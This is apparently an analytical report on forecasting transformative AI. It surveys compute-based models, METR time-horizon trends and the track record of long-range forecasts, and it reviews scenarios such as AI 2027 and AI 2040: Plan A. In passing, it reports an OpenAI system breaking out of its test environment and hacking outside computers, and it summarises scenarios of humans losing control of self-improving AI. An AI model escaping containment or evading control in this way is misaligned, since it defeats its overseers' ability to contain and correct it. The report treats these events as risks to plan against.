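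Underestimated algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Both forecasters had allowed for efficiency gains of about 30 per cent a year, but efficiency tripled each year. Cotra had relied mainly on work by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. The review suggests that progress was instead faster for the most advanced systems, because they still had plenty of easy improvements left, while researchers had already found those in image classification, an older problem. Cotra had warned that she had studied algorithmic progress less than her other inputs.

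Yudkowsky was probably right that 2050 was too late, but the change of method he predicted hasn't been the reason. Progress since 2020 has come from scaling up deep learning, much as Cotra described, only faster. But a model that gives 2050 with one set of plausible inputs and 2030 with another can't provide much independent support for either date. A forecaster who already believed in 2050 could easily, without noticing, have chosen inputs that led there.

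The requirement remains untested because nobody has trained a system that everyone agrees is transformative. The review argues that AI's growing ability to complete long tasks has already ruled out the short-horizon anchor. That conclusion seems premature, because the length of task a system can complete is different from the amount of experience behind each piece of training feedback.

### When AI speeds up AI research

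Cotra's trends depend on human researchers and ordinary investment, so they speed up if AI does some of the research. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model adds this feedback. In the model, as AI improves, it takes over a growing share of tasks in the economy, including chip and algorithm design, which brings the next improvement sooner. Adding this feedback alone moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

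Whether the feedback becomes explosive depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose better algorithms let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress accelerates if the doubled workforce finds the next doubling in less time than the last one took. It slows if the next doubling is more than twice as hard to find, or if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on.

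Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, applies a similar feedback loop to the whole economy. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute, more effective compute allows AI to do a larger share of work, and the extra output pays for more investment. Epoch designed it to explore how automation and growth affect each other, so it is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting the year AI will reach a milestone.

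According to the February 2026 review of Cotra's model, AI had barely begun to speed up AI research, but there is now evidence that this is happening. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with the research probably explains most of the speed-up.

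### Extrapolating the length of tasks

METR also produces the trend that recent forecasts rely on most. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR (November 2026) reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

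A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times 27 hours, or a little over six doublings. If the trend continues, AI would reach year-long tasks in autumn 2028 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, or a year later with one of 5.5 months. Because growth is exponential, the task length chosen as the threshold has little effect on the date. Raising it from one month of work to three years delays the date by only about 19 months at the faster rate.

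The much more important questions are whether the trend will continue and whether it measures the right thing. METR's tasks have answers that can be checked, and a system that can finish a year-long programming project might still be poor at choosing which project is worth a year of work. METR does find that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, but a doubling time for software can't be assumed to hold for all work.

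The AI Futures Model, from the organisation behind *AI 2027*, combines this trend with effective compute and research feedback. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original version used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute reaching this milestone would take.

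In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also reduced the task length that a model must be able to complete 80 per cent of the time, from three years to one. At a steady four-month doubling time, that reduction accounts for only about six months of his shift, so most of it came from the faster trend.

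Later in 2026 the team added two other ways to set the threshold, because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. One uses the revenue of AI companies. The other uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. It extrapolates the part of the uplift that AI adds, which is the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that the added part doubled every five months, and that the threshold was an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the added part would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

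All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which reassured him to some extent, although the same person had chosen the inputs for each. Much of the evidence on uplift comes from surveys of AI companies' staff, who may well overestimate it. In November the team moved its dates forward again, and it now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Sarma and colleagues think models like these need independent testing as demanding as that for climate models, with outsiders challenging the main assumptions and comparing predictions with results. This is especially important for the AI Futures Model, because its authors also campaign for the policies its dates seem to support.

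### The case for several decades

Some people who work with these trends do not expect AGI soon. In 2025 Ege Erdil, a forecaster formerly at Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, meaning every job a person can do from a computer.

The main reason for expecting a date that late is that computing power can't keep growing at its present rate. Part of the growth comes from companies spending more each year, and eventually they will run out of money, electricity or chip factories. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until 2030 and by 0.3 a year after that. A gap of twelve orders in 2020 would then close in about 2037 rather than 2032, and a gap of fifteen in about 2047 rather than 2035. Once growth slows, an error of three orders in the estimated compute requirement shifts the date by ten years instead of three. Forecasts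 of this kind therefore tend to place AGI either before the slowdown or long after it.

People who expect advanced AI to take several decades also doubt that automated research can make up for slower growth in computing power, since experiments need chips as well as ideas. They point out that each new ability has revealed others that AI still lacks, such as learning reliably on the job over months.

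The events of 2026 weaken this case without refuting it. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed is hard to reconcile with the claim that a shortage of chips will cancel out the benefit of AI researchers. But a doubling is much less than an intelligence explosion, and the expected slowdown in spending hasn't happened, so nobody knows yet whether AI research can keep up its pace without ever larger budgets.

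Davidson also made a forecast that ignores computing trends almost completely. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, he asked what someone should expect who knew only that researchers had been trying to build AGI since 1956 and had not succeeded. He used the history of other research fields with ambitious goals to choose a starting chance of success, with a central value of 1 in 300 for the first year. Each year of failure then lowers the estimate for the next. After n years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

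m / (299 + n + m)

In 2020 n was 64, which gives a probability of about 4 per cent by 2036 and 18 per cent by 2100. When Davidson counted growth in the number of researchers and in computing power as well as years, his overall estimate rose to about 8 per cent by 2036.

This calculation is a useful check on the claim that AGI arriving soon would be unprecedented, because even someone who knew nothing about modern AI shouldn't have dismissed the possibility. It is now a bad guide to when AGI will arrive, because the formula counts 2026 as another year of failure and slightly lowers the probability of AGI, regardless of AI progress that year.

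### The policies built into the models

All of these dates depend on what governments do, though people rarely mention this when they quote them. Cotra's report did not try to model outside events that might halt AI research, and Epoch AI lists this omission among the report's limitations. In Davidson's takeoff model, companies can use AI in research as soon as it is good enough, without waiting for a regulator's approval. GATE allocates investment to AI according to its economic return. The AI Futures team now states that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Extending METR's trend assumes that the conditions of the past few years, including light regulation and fast-growing investment, will last. Davidson's calculation from past research fields is a partial exception, because the histories of those fields include ordinary regulation and funding cuts, but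 not a deliberate international halt.

Cotra based her spending ceiling on government-funded programmes such as the Manhattan Project and Apollo. A training run that costs 1 per cent of a large country's GDP would probably need a government's goodwill, and perhaps its money.

A reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* pointed out that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, every forecast that had assumed no regulation would look badly wrong, even if its technical reasoning had been perfect. The reader added that models based on computing power make such a delay easier to imagine, because they treat chips as the main constraint, and chips come from a small number of multi-billion-dollar factories that a government can easily find and control.

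A forecast for 2030 that assumes no slowdown can't show that a slowdown is impossible. A minister who cites it to argue that AGI is coming whatever the country does is mistaking an assumption of the forecast for its result. To learn what a licensing law would change, the minister needs to compare a forecast that includes the law with one that doesn't.

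## How accurate long-range forecasts have been

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI by 2050. The closest available evidence comes from old long-range forecasts on other subjects, early predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed, and recent AI forecasts that looked only a few months or years ahead. Researchers who checked such forecasts have reported accuracy from 14 per cent to about 80 per cent. Much of that spread comes from how they defined a correct forecast and which forecasts they chose to check.

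Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for evidence on forecasts of ten years or more for Open Philanthropy, which relies on such forecasts when it makes grants. He found a few studies, commissioned another, and concluded that it was hard to learn much from any of them. Part of the problem is vague wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to judge, because a computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, and whether that counts depends on what "high-IQ" meant.

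Most of the old forecasters also gave no probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Being right half the time is a good result at 50 per cent confidence but a bad one at 90. A high score may also only mean that the forecasts were easy, unless there is a simple rival method to compare it with. Muehlhauser found that the organisers of even the best-known long-range forecasting exercises had apparently never checked the results, so participants had little reason to try hard. Today's AI surveys are better because they collect probabilities and define their terms. They still lack an obvious baseline, since nobody knows how often something like AGI arrives.

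### Technology twenty or thirty years ahead

The most encouraging result comes from two officials at the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, from sources including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true, and the average score was 0.76. A technology counted as having arrived if anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale or begun using one, even experimentally.

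Kott and Perconti contrast this with an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts made eleven or more years ahead succeeded. The two studies measured success differently. Fye's team required the event to happen close to the forecast year, within a margin of 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 had to come true between 2004 and 2016. Kott and Perconti gave a full score to any forecast whose subject existed by 2020, even if it had arrived in 2001. Forecasters may be much better at predicting what will happen than when. The 14 per cent figure is more relevant to AI timelines because they predict when something will happen, though Fye's team left out forecasts of more than 20 years.

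The 0.76 also makes the forecasts look better than they were in other ways. Kott and Perconti dropped statements too vague to score, and had no simple forecasting method to compare the forecasters with. Some of the forecasts also contradict each other, so a general reading them in the 1990s would have had to guess which to believe. One author expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles by 2020, while two others expected airborne lasers able to destroy enemy aircraft.

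The most serious gap, which Kott and Perconti point out themselves, is that they didn't count important technologies that none of their sources predicted. Even if all 81 forecasts were correct, an army relying on them could be unprepared for the most important weapon. Kott and Perconti still recommend such forecasts, and in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025) they argue that NATO can use them to manage its research.

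Accuracy varied by subject, averaging 0.87 for forecasts about sensors, communications and other information technology and 0.65 for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) had found the same pattern in a 1967 list of 100 innovations considered "very likely" by 2000. A panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications were correct. Albright attributed this to the fact that computing power was already growing steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. This lends some support to the compute-based models in the previous section where they project the supply of computing power, but not to their other main input, the amount of computing power that AGI needs, because there are no past AGIs from which to draw a trend.

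### World politics over 25 years

The most careful test of long-range judgement is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). The study scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Participants estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions.

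Each forecast received a Brier score, (f − x)², where f is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists and other well-educated forecasters with two mechanical rules. One always predicted no change, and the other always gave the true frequency of change for the period, which nobody could have known in advance.

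| Forecast | Specialists | Non-specialists | True frequency | No change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

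Everyone's forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they looked, but even at 25 years people beat both rules. The nuclear specialists did best. On average, they gave the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years a 72 per cent chance of doing so, and the rest 9 per cent. Non-specialists gave them 52 and 13 per cent. The specialists spent about a minute on each country. On borders, specialist knowledge made no difference.

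Some things can therefore be forecast 25 years ahead, but the nuclear result depends on just three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and fifteen specialists. Tetlock's team also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". A nuclear specialist in 1997 knew which governments wanted a bomb and who was trying to stop them, and most of that stayed true for years. AI is very different, because the best systems of five years ago are already obsolete.

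Two of the study's smaller findings apply more directly to AI timelines. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most at the 25-year range, which is a reason to prefer a panel's combined forecast to that of one well-known person. Forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period lengthened. If an event has a constant 10 per cent chance in every five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Most people who started at 10 per cent or higher gave lower probabilities for the later dates than this formula implies, and the nuclear specialists, who were the most accurate, came closest to it. The chance of AGI needn't be constant, but someone who gives it 10 per cent within five years and only 15 per cent within 25 ought to have a reason for thinking it becomes much less likely after the first five years.

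### Old predictions of human-level AI

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since 1950, when Alan Turing predicted how machines would perform in conversation by 2000. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 dated predictions made since then. Their best-known conclusion, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was mistaken because they had misread a spreadsheet column, as Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. They thought the column recorded whether the person making a prediction was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

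Armstrong also sorted the predictions by who had made them. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54 per cent of predictions put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's predictions put it more than 75 years away. The samples are small and can't show which group was right, but they suggest that people who choose to work on AGI expect it sooner than others do. Dates given by a company's staff may reflect this tendency.

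Another of the paper's findings still holds because it doesn't depend on who the experts were. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which supports the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found much less support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

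Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, all because the forecaster expected AI too soon. These failures show that some early dates were badly wrong, but they can't show that forecasters as a whole tended to predict AI too early, because no other kind of failure was possible by then. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2070, for example, could not have been proved wrong by 2012, even if that date turns out to be decades too late.

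Recent forecasts also do not follow the twenty-years-away pattern, in which the predicted date moves later as time passes. The median forecast on Metaculus was 50 years away in 2020 and about seven years away in early 2026, so the predicted date moved about 37 years earlier.

Armstrong and Sotala also suggested why it is so hard to predict when AI will arrive. In their view, people are fairly good at predicting *grind*, meaning progress that comes from money and hard work, but bad at predicting *insight*, meaning progress that depends on a new idea. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. They asked how anyone could begin to estimate when that would happen.

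Todd reported that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Most researchers surveyed in 2024 had expected such a result decades later, which fits the warning that it is hard to predict when an insight will come. The result may fit less well with the idea that grind and insight are separate. If the solution needed a new idea, then years of investment in chips, data and engineering may have produced a system that can supply one. AGI may still require a major new idea, but people may not have to find it unaided. No one can be confident that this idea is decades away if its timing can't be predicted.

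### AI forecasts that have come due

Forecasts over shorter periods are the only direct evidence of how well people predict modern AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk asked 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of them have known answers. These include questions on renewable energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's September 2025 report, found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and understanding of long texts.

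The LEAP experts also underestimated progress on a hard coding test. Their median forecast was a score of 33 per cent by 2030, which a model matched almost at once. However, the test has only 15 problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that the new model had solved five, when the leading older models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still too low, but the jump in ability was smaller than the scores suggest. The top quarter of superforecasters did much better than the median expert, expecting at least 60 per cent by 2030.

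LEAP's forecasts of time horizons became outdated even faster. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

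METR's later figure of up to 27 hours can't be used to measure how far off the panel was, because it applies to tasks that models complete half the time, and to a newer set of tasks. As a rough estimate, if the 80 per cent horizon has kept doubling every 3.6 months since May, the rate METR reports for its time horizons, it will be nearly 14 hours at the end of 2026, about four times the experts' median forecast. It would have passed eight hours in October. The median expert expected it to pass eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037.

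Not every group has been too slow. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them early in AI careers and expecting rapid progress, forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
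| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

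The survey's benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, with two almost exact, two too low and one too high. The almost exact forecast on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 per cent to about 25 per cent. The median forecast was about 30 per cent too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 per cent too high among those who answered after it, so combining the two groups brought the overall median closer to the actual result.

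Outside the benchmarks, the same people did worse. They underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Their forecast of public worry about technology was three times too high. They gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. One event can't prove a 30 per cent forecast wrong, but in their written reasons many wrongly doubted that AI could give useful help to people without expert training.

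Respondents could also give a range that they were 80 per cent sure contained the answer. If they had judged their uncertainty well, about 80 per cent of the ranges would have contained it. On three of the five benchmarks, 86 or 87 per cent did. On revenue, only 58 per cent did, which means many respondents were overconfident about revenue.

### From short-range skill to long-range dates

The AI Futures Project notes that the 2025 respondents had a median date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence and were about right on benchmarks, which "naively" suggests that AI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected such machines after 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected them sooner. Their scores were very slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. A year of results therefore gave no reason to trust one group's long-range date over the other's.

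Forecasters can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose forecast dates differ in large part because they disagree about how far benchmark progress reflects progress towards replacing human workers. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy, with quick feedback and one job at a time, while real AI research involves huge codebases and many simultaneous tasks. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score for the next five years correctly and still be wrong about when companies will be able to do without human researchers.

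Effects on society may not always lag behind benchmarks. A group of AI enthusiasts greatly underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow in 2025 and greatly overestimated how fast public concern about AI would grow. Forecasts of jobs, laws and public opinion in 2050 need their own track record, which barely exists so far.

Tetlock's results give some hope that short-range forecasting skill can carry over to longer ranges. The nuclear specialists were more accurate than other people at every range. On questions about borders, accuracy fell faster as the range grew, and specialist knowledge did not help even at five years. But these comparisons used the same questions over longer periods, while a forecaster who goes from predicting next year's coding score to predicting the year of AGI is answering a different question as well as looking further ahead.

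When broad expert panels have missed on recent benchmarks, they have mostly predicted slower progress than occurred, and a panel that keeps underestimating progress over months may well be doing the same over decades. That is a good reason to give early dates more weight than LEAP's median of 2050 would suggest. How much more is unclear, because nobody knows how many years of error in an AGI date correspond to an error of a few hours in a time horizon.

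Recent revisions towards earlier dates are weaker evidence than they look. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction sites and computing models all show it. But these methods are not very independent, because the people behind them read the same news and react to the same new AI models. Sarma and colleagues also note that the field has few resolved forecasts to check its accuracy against, so nobody can tell from past results whether a given revision was the right size.

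A forecaster who moves a predicted date from 2060 to 2047 has admitted that the old date was probably wrong, but the new one could still be too late, or now too early. The FrontierMath forecasts were too low at first, then too high within a few weeks, after forecasters saw one impressive result.

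## Scenarios and plans that reach to 2040 and beyond

Governments have to plan for advanced AI even though nobody can say with much confidence when it will arrive. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* points out that forecasters have no record of similar transitions to start from. Scenario writers don't need such a record, because they only have to describe a future that could happen. Some people use AI scenarios to test a policy against several futures. Others describe one future in detail as a forecast, or start from a future they want and work back to the present.

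### Testing one policy against several futures

An exploratory exercise starts with questions that matter to a policy but can't yet be answered, such as how fast AI will improve and how many companies will control it. The team combines different answers into a handful of futures and checks that each is internally consistent. It then considers how the policy would fare in each one. If the policy fails in any of them, the team can change it, add a fallback or knowingly accept the risk.

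The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) built its five futures in roughly this way. Its staff drafted them, then revised them after structured feedback from an independent group of experts. Each future has a year-by-year storyline with several possible endings, and CFG identifies the points where policymakers face key decisions. The British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* is meant to give officials a shared baseline for planning. Departments that test their plans against the same futures can compare the results. The scenarios' horizon is too short, though, to help much with a reform that will take until 2040.

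*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the American economy to 2030. On the modest path, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Officials can test a policy against these paths without agreeing on how likely the extreme one is. Suppose a government pays unemployment benefit out of a tax on wages. The tax would easily fund the benefit on the modest path. On the extreme path, claims would rise sharply while wages fell by a quarter as a share of the economy, so the government would want the legal power to draw on other taxes.

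A policy that passes every test is safe only against the futures that somebody thought of. The army forecasts from the 1990s had the same limit.

### Telling one future in detail

*AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to forecast AI by telling a single story. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then kept adding what would most likely happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded that version and started over. In the story, companies automate AI research in 2027, AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and humans lose control of them. The team later wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises, in which the leading company slows down.

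The story reached millions of readers, including the American vice-president, JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *City Journal*, an American policy magazine, has charged that such stories promote regulation. The charge has some merit. *AI 2027* makes no recommendations, but in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a website about law and national security, Daniel Kokotajlo offered it as a picture of what "muddling through" might look like. Someone who uses a forecast that way is arguing for intervention. The forecast could still be correct, and readers have to judge it on its evidence, whatever its authors hope to achieve. Their next scenario is openly an argument for regulation.

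### Working back from a desired future

In *backcasting*, planners first describe a future they want and think possible, though not necessarily likely. They then ask what would have to be in place just before it, what would have to come before that, and so on until they reach something a person or institution could do now.

RAND and the Long Run Institute used backcasting in a workshop on AI. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, did something similar on a larger scale in *Work/Technology 2050*. Its three scenarios for mid-century were a mixed bag, a future of political and economic turmoil, and a "self-actualization economy" in which people no longer have to work for a living. Workshops in many countries then used the scenarios to propose actions for governments, businesses, schools and others. In Imagining the Digital Future's *AI's impact by 2040*, Jerome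 Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project, hopes that the move to such an economy will have begun by 2040. A government that shares this hope could work backwards to the income schemes it would need to try in the 2030s. But backcasting can't settle disagreement about the goal itself, which a government would reject if its voters valued paid work for its own sake.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, found a missing step by the same kind of reasoning. According to its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), the project's staff were writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman AI programmer. They realised that a robust agreement would need ways for each country to check on the other, and that much of the technology for this didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it at an earlier point in the story, and developing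 it also became one of their priorities in real life.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the finished story in July 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team chose 2030 partly because *AI 2027* had already covered an earlier date. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, also had 2030 as his median forecast, though Kokotajlo considered it rather late. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan addresses five dangers, in order of priority: humans losing control of AI, a few people gaining enormous power through it, a third world war, mass unemployment, and terrorists using AI to make weapons.

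In the story AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and the winner has five options, listed here from fastest to slowest:

| Plan | What the United States does |
| --- | --- |
| D | Races to superintelligence at full speed |
| C | Slows by a few months but keeps its lead over China |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, by anything from strict export controls to sabotage or military strikes |
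| A | Agrees with China on a gradual build-up that each can verify |
| S | Agrees with China to shut development down |

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms-control deal, and most of the work went into making it hard to cheat. The deal mainly controls the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, because only a few companies can design them and only a few factories can make them. America and China would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records and the size of the data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of *AI 2027* who also wrote parts of the new scenario, reports the team's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The chips would go to licensed data centres that both countries could audit. The monitoring equipment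 would take another year or two to develop.

Companies would do research and train new models in one set of data centres, where all their work would be public. The team calls this *total research transparency*. A second set would only run finished models for customers, whose activity would stay as private as it is now. Engineers would limit the connections between chips there so that nobody could train a model efficiently. Publishing all research would let outsiders see who was breaking the rules. It would also reveal each company's best methods. The team intends this because it wants companies in many countries to catch up so that no single one dominates.

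The story then runs through these stages:

1. In 2027 and 2028 Congress passes a transparency law and other modest reforms, but the race continues.
2. In 2029 the United States and China make their deal.
3. In the early 2030s companies train better models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts. Large numbers of these AIs work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.
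5. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few critical matters, such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

This is slow only compared with 2030. Kokotajlo expects economies to grow so fast in the 2030s that governments would want to limit them to about one doubling a year. By the mid-2030s, only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work, and the government would support people through a "citizen's dividend". By contrast, the experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected growth of around 4 per cent a year even with rapid AI progress.

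The team doesn't want a much longer delay because it thinks the deal would break down over time. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the American and Russian arms treaties, which held for decades but expired in 2026. A country that had hidden 1.5 per cent of its chips might use them to build something dangerous in a little over a decade. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until small laboratories could train dangerous models and inspectors couldn't find all of those laboratories.

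A deal that broke down late could leave the world worse off than no deal, because by then there might be a hundred times as many chips. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, so a hundred times the computing power would make it about ten times as fast. If getting from fully automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year in 2030, it might then take five weeks. The plan's safeguard is *mutually assured compute destruction*. Both governments would hold switches that could destroy the new data centres in an emergency. In case the switches failed, America could also build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

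Kokotajlo and colleagues describe this as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". They assume that the American government takes their advice, and try to predict how China, companies and the economy would respond. They don't expect the government to take it. In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment and hacked into outside computers. Kokotajlo then raised his estimate of the chance of Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent, and cut his estimate for Plan D from 30 to 20 per cent.

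### Scenario scrutiny

The team wrote its proposals as a story because it believes many AI policies seem workable only in the abstract. Its test, *scenario scrutiny*, is to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes things better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each government and company is acting in its own interests. The writer should then notice if a treaty works only because nobody looks for a way around it.

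The AI Futures Project gives legal liability as an example of a policy that fails. Suppose Congress passes a law in 2026 that makes AI companies pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they weren't careless. By 2027 the leading American company is using an AI called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether Agent-4 is aligned. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but it will lose its lead if it shuts Agent-4 down. The law may have prevented some risky products earlier, but it does little to resolve this dilemma, and courts might not survive a real loss of control to award damages.

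This objection is fair against liability as a complete answer to the race, but weaker against liability as one law among several, because a company that feared huge claims might have been more careful before it built Agent-4. The AI Futures Project accepts that a law can be worth having even if it solves only part of the problem, and that the result depends on the scenario. Someone mainly worried about criminals misusing AI could write a scenario in which liability works well. The project suggests that supporters of a modest policy start from the future they expect and see how much they have to change it before their policy makes a difference.

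Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The team compares the test to asking a builder for blueprints. A client should want to see them but may still decide not to hire the builder.

### The main disputes over Plan A

Many critics reject the plan because they reject its forecast. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found it so implausible that he struggled to know where to begin, because he doesn't think superintelligence would be anything close to all-powerful. The blogger Zvi takes the plan seriously without endorsing it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan, and writes that something this disruptive would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050. The plan therefore still faces the problems of AI timelines, even though it is called a recommendation.

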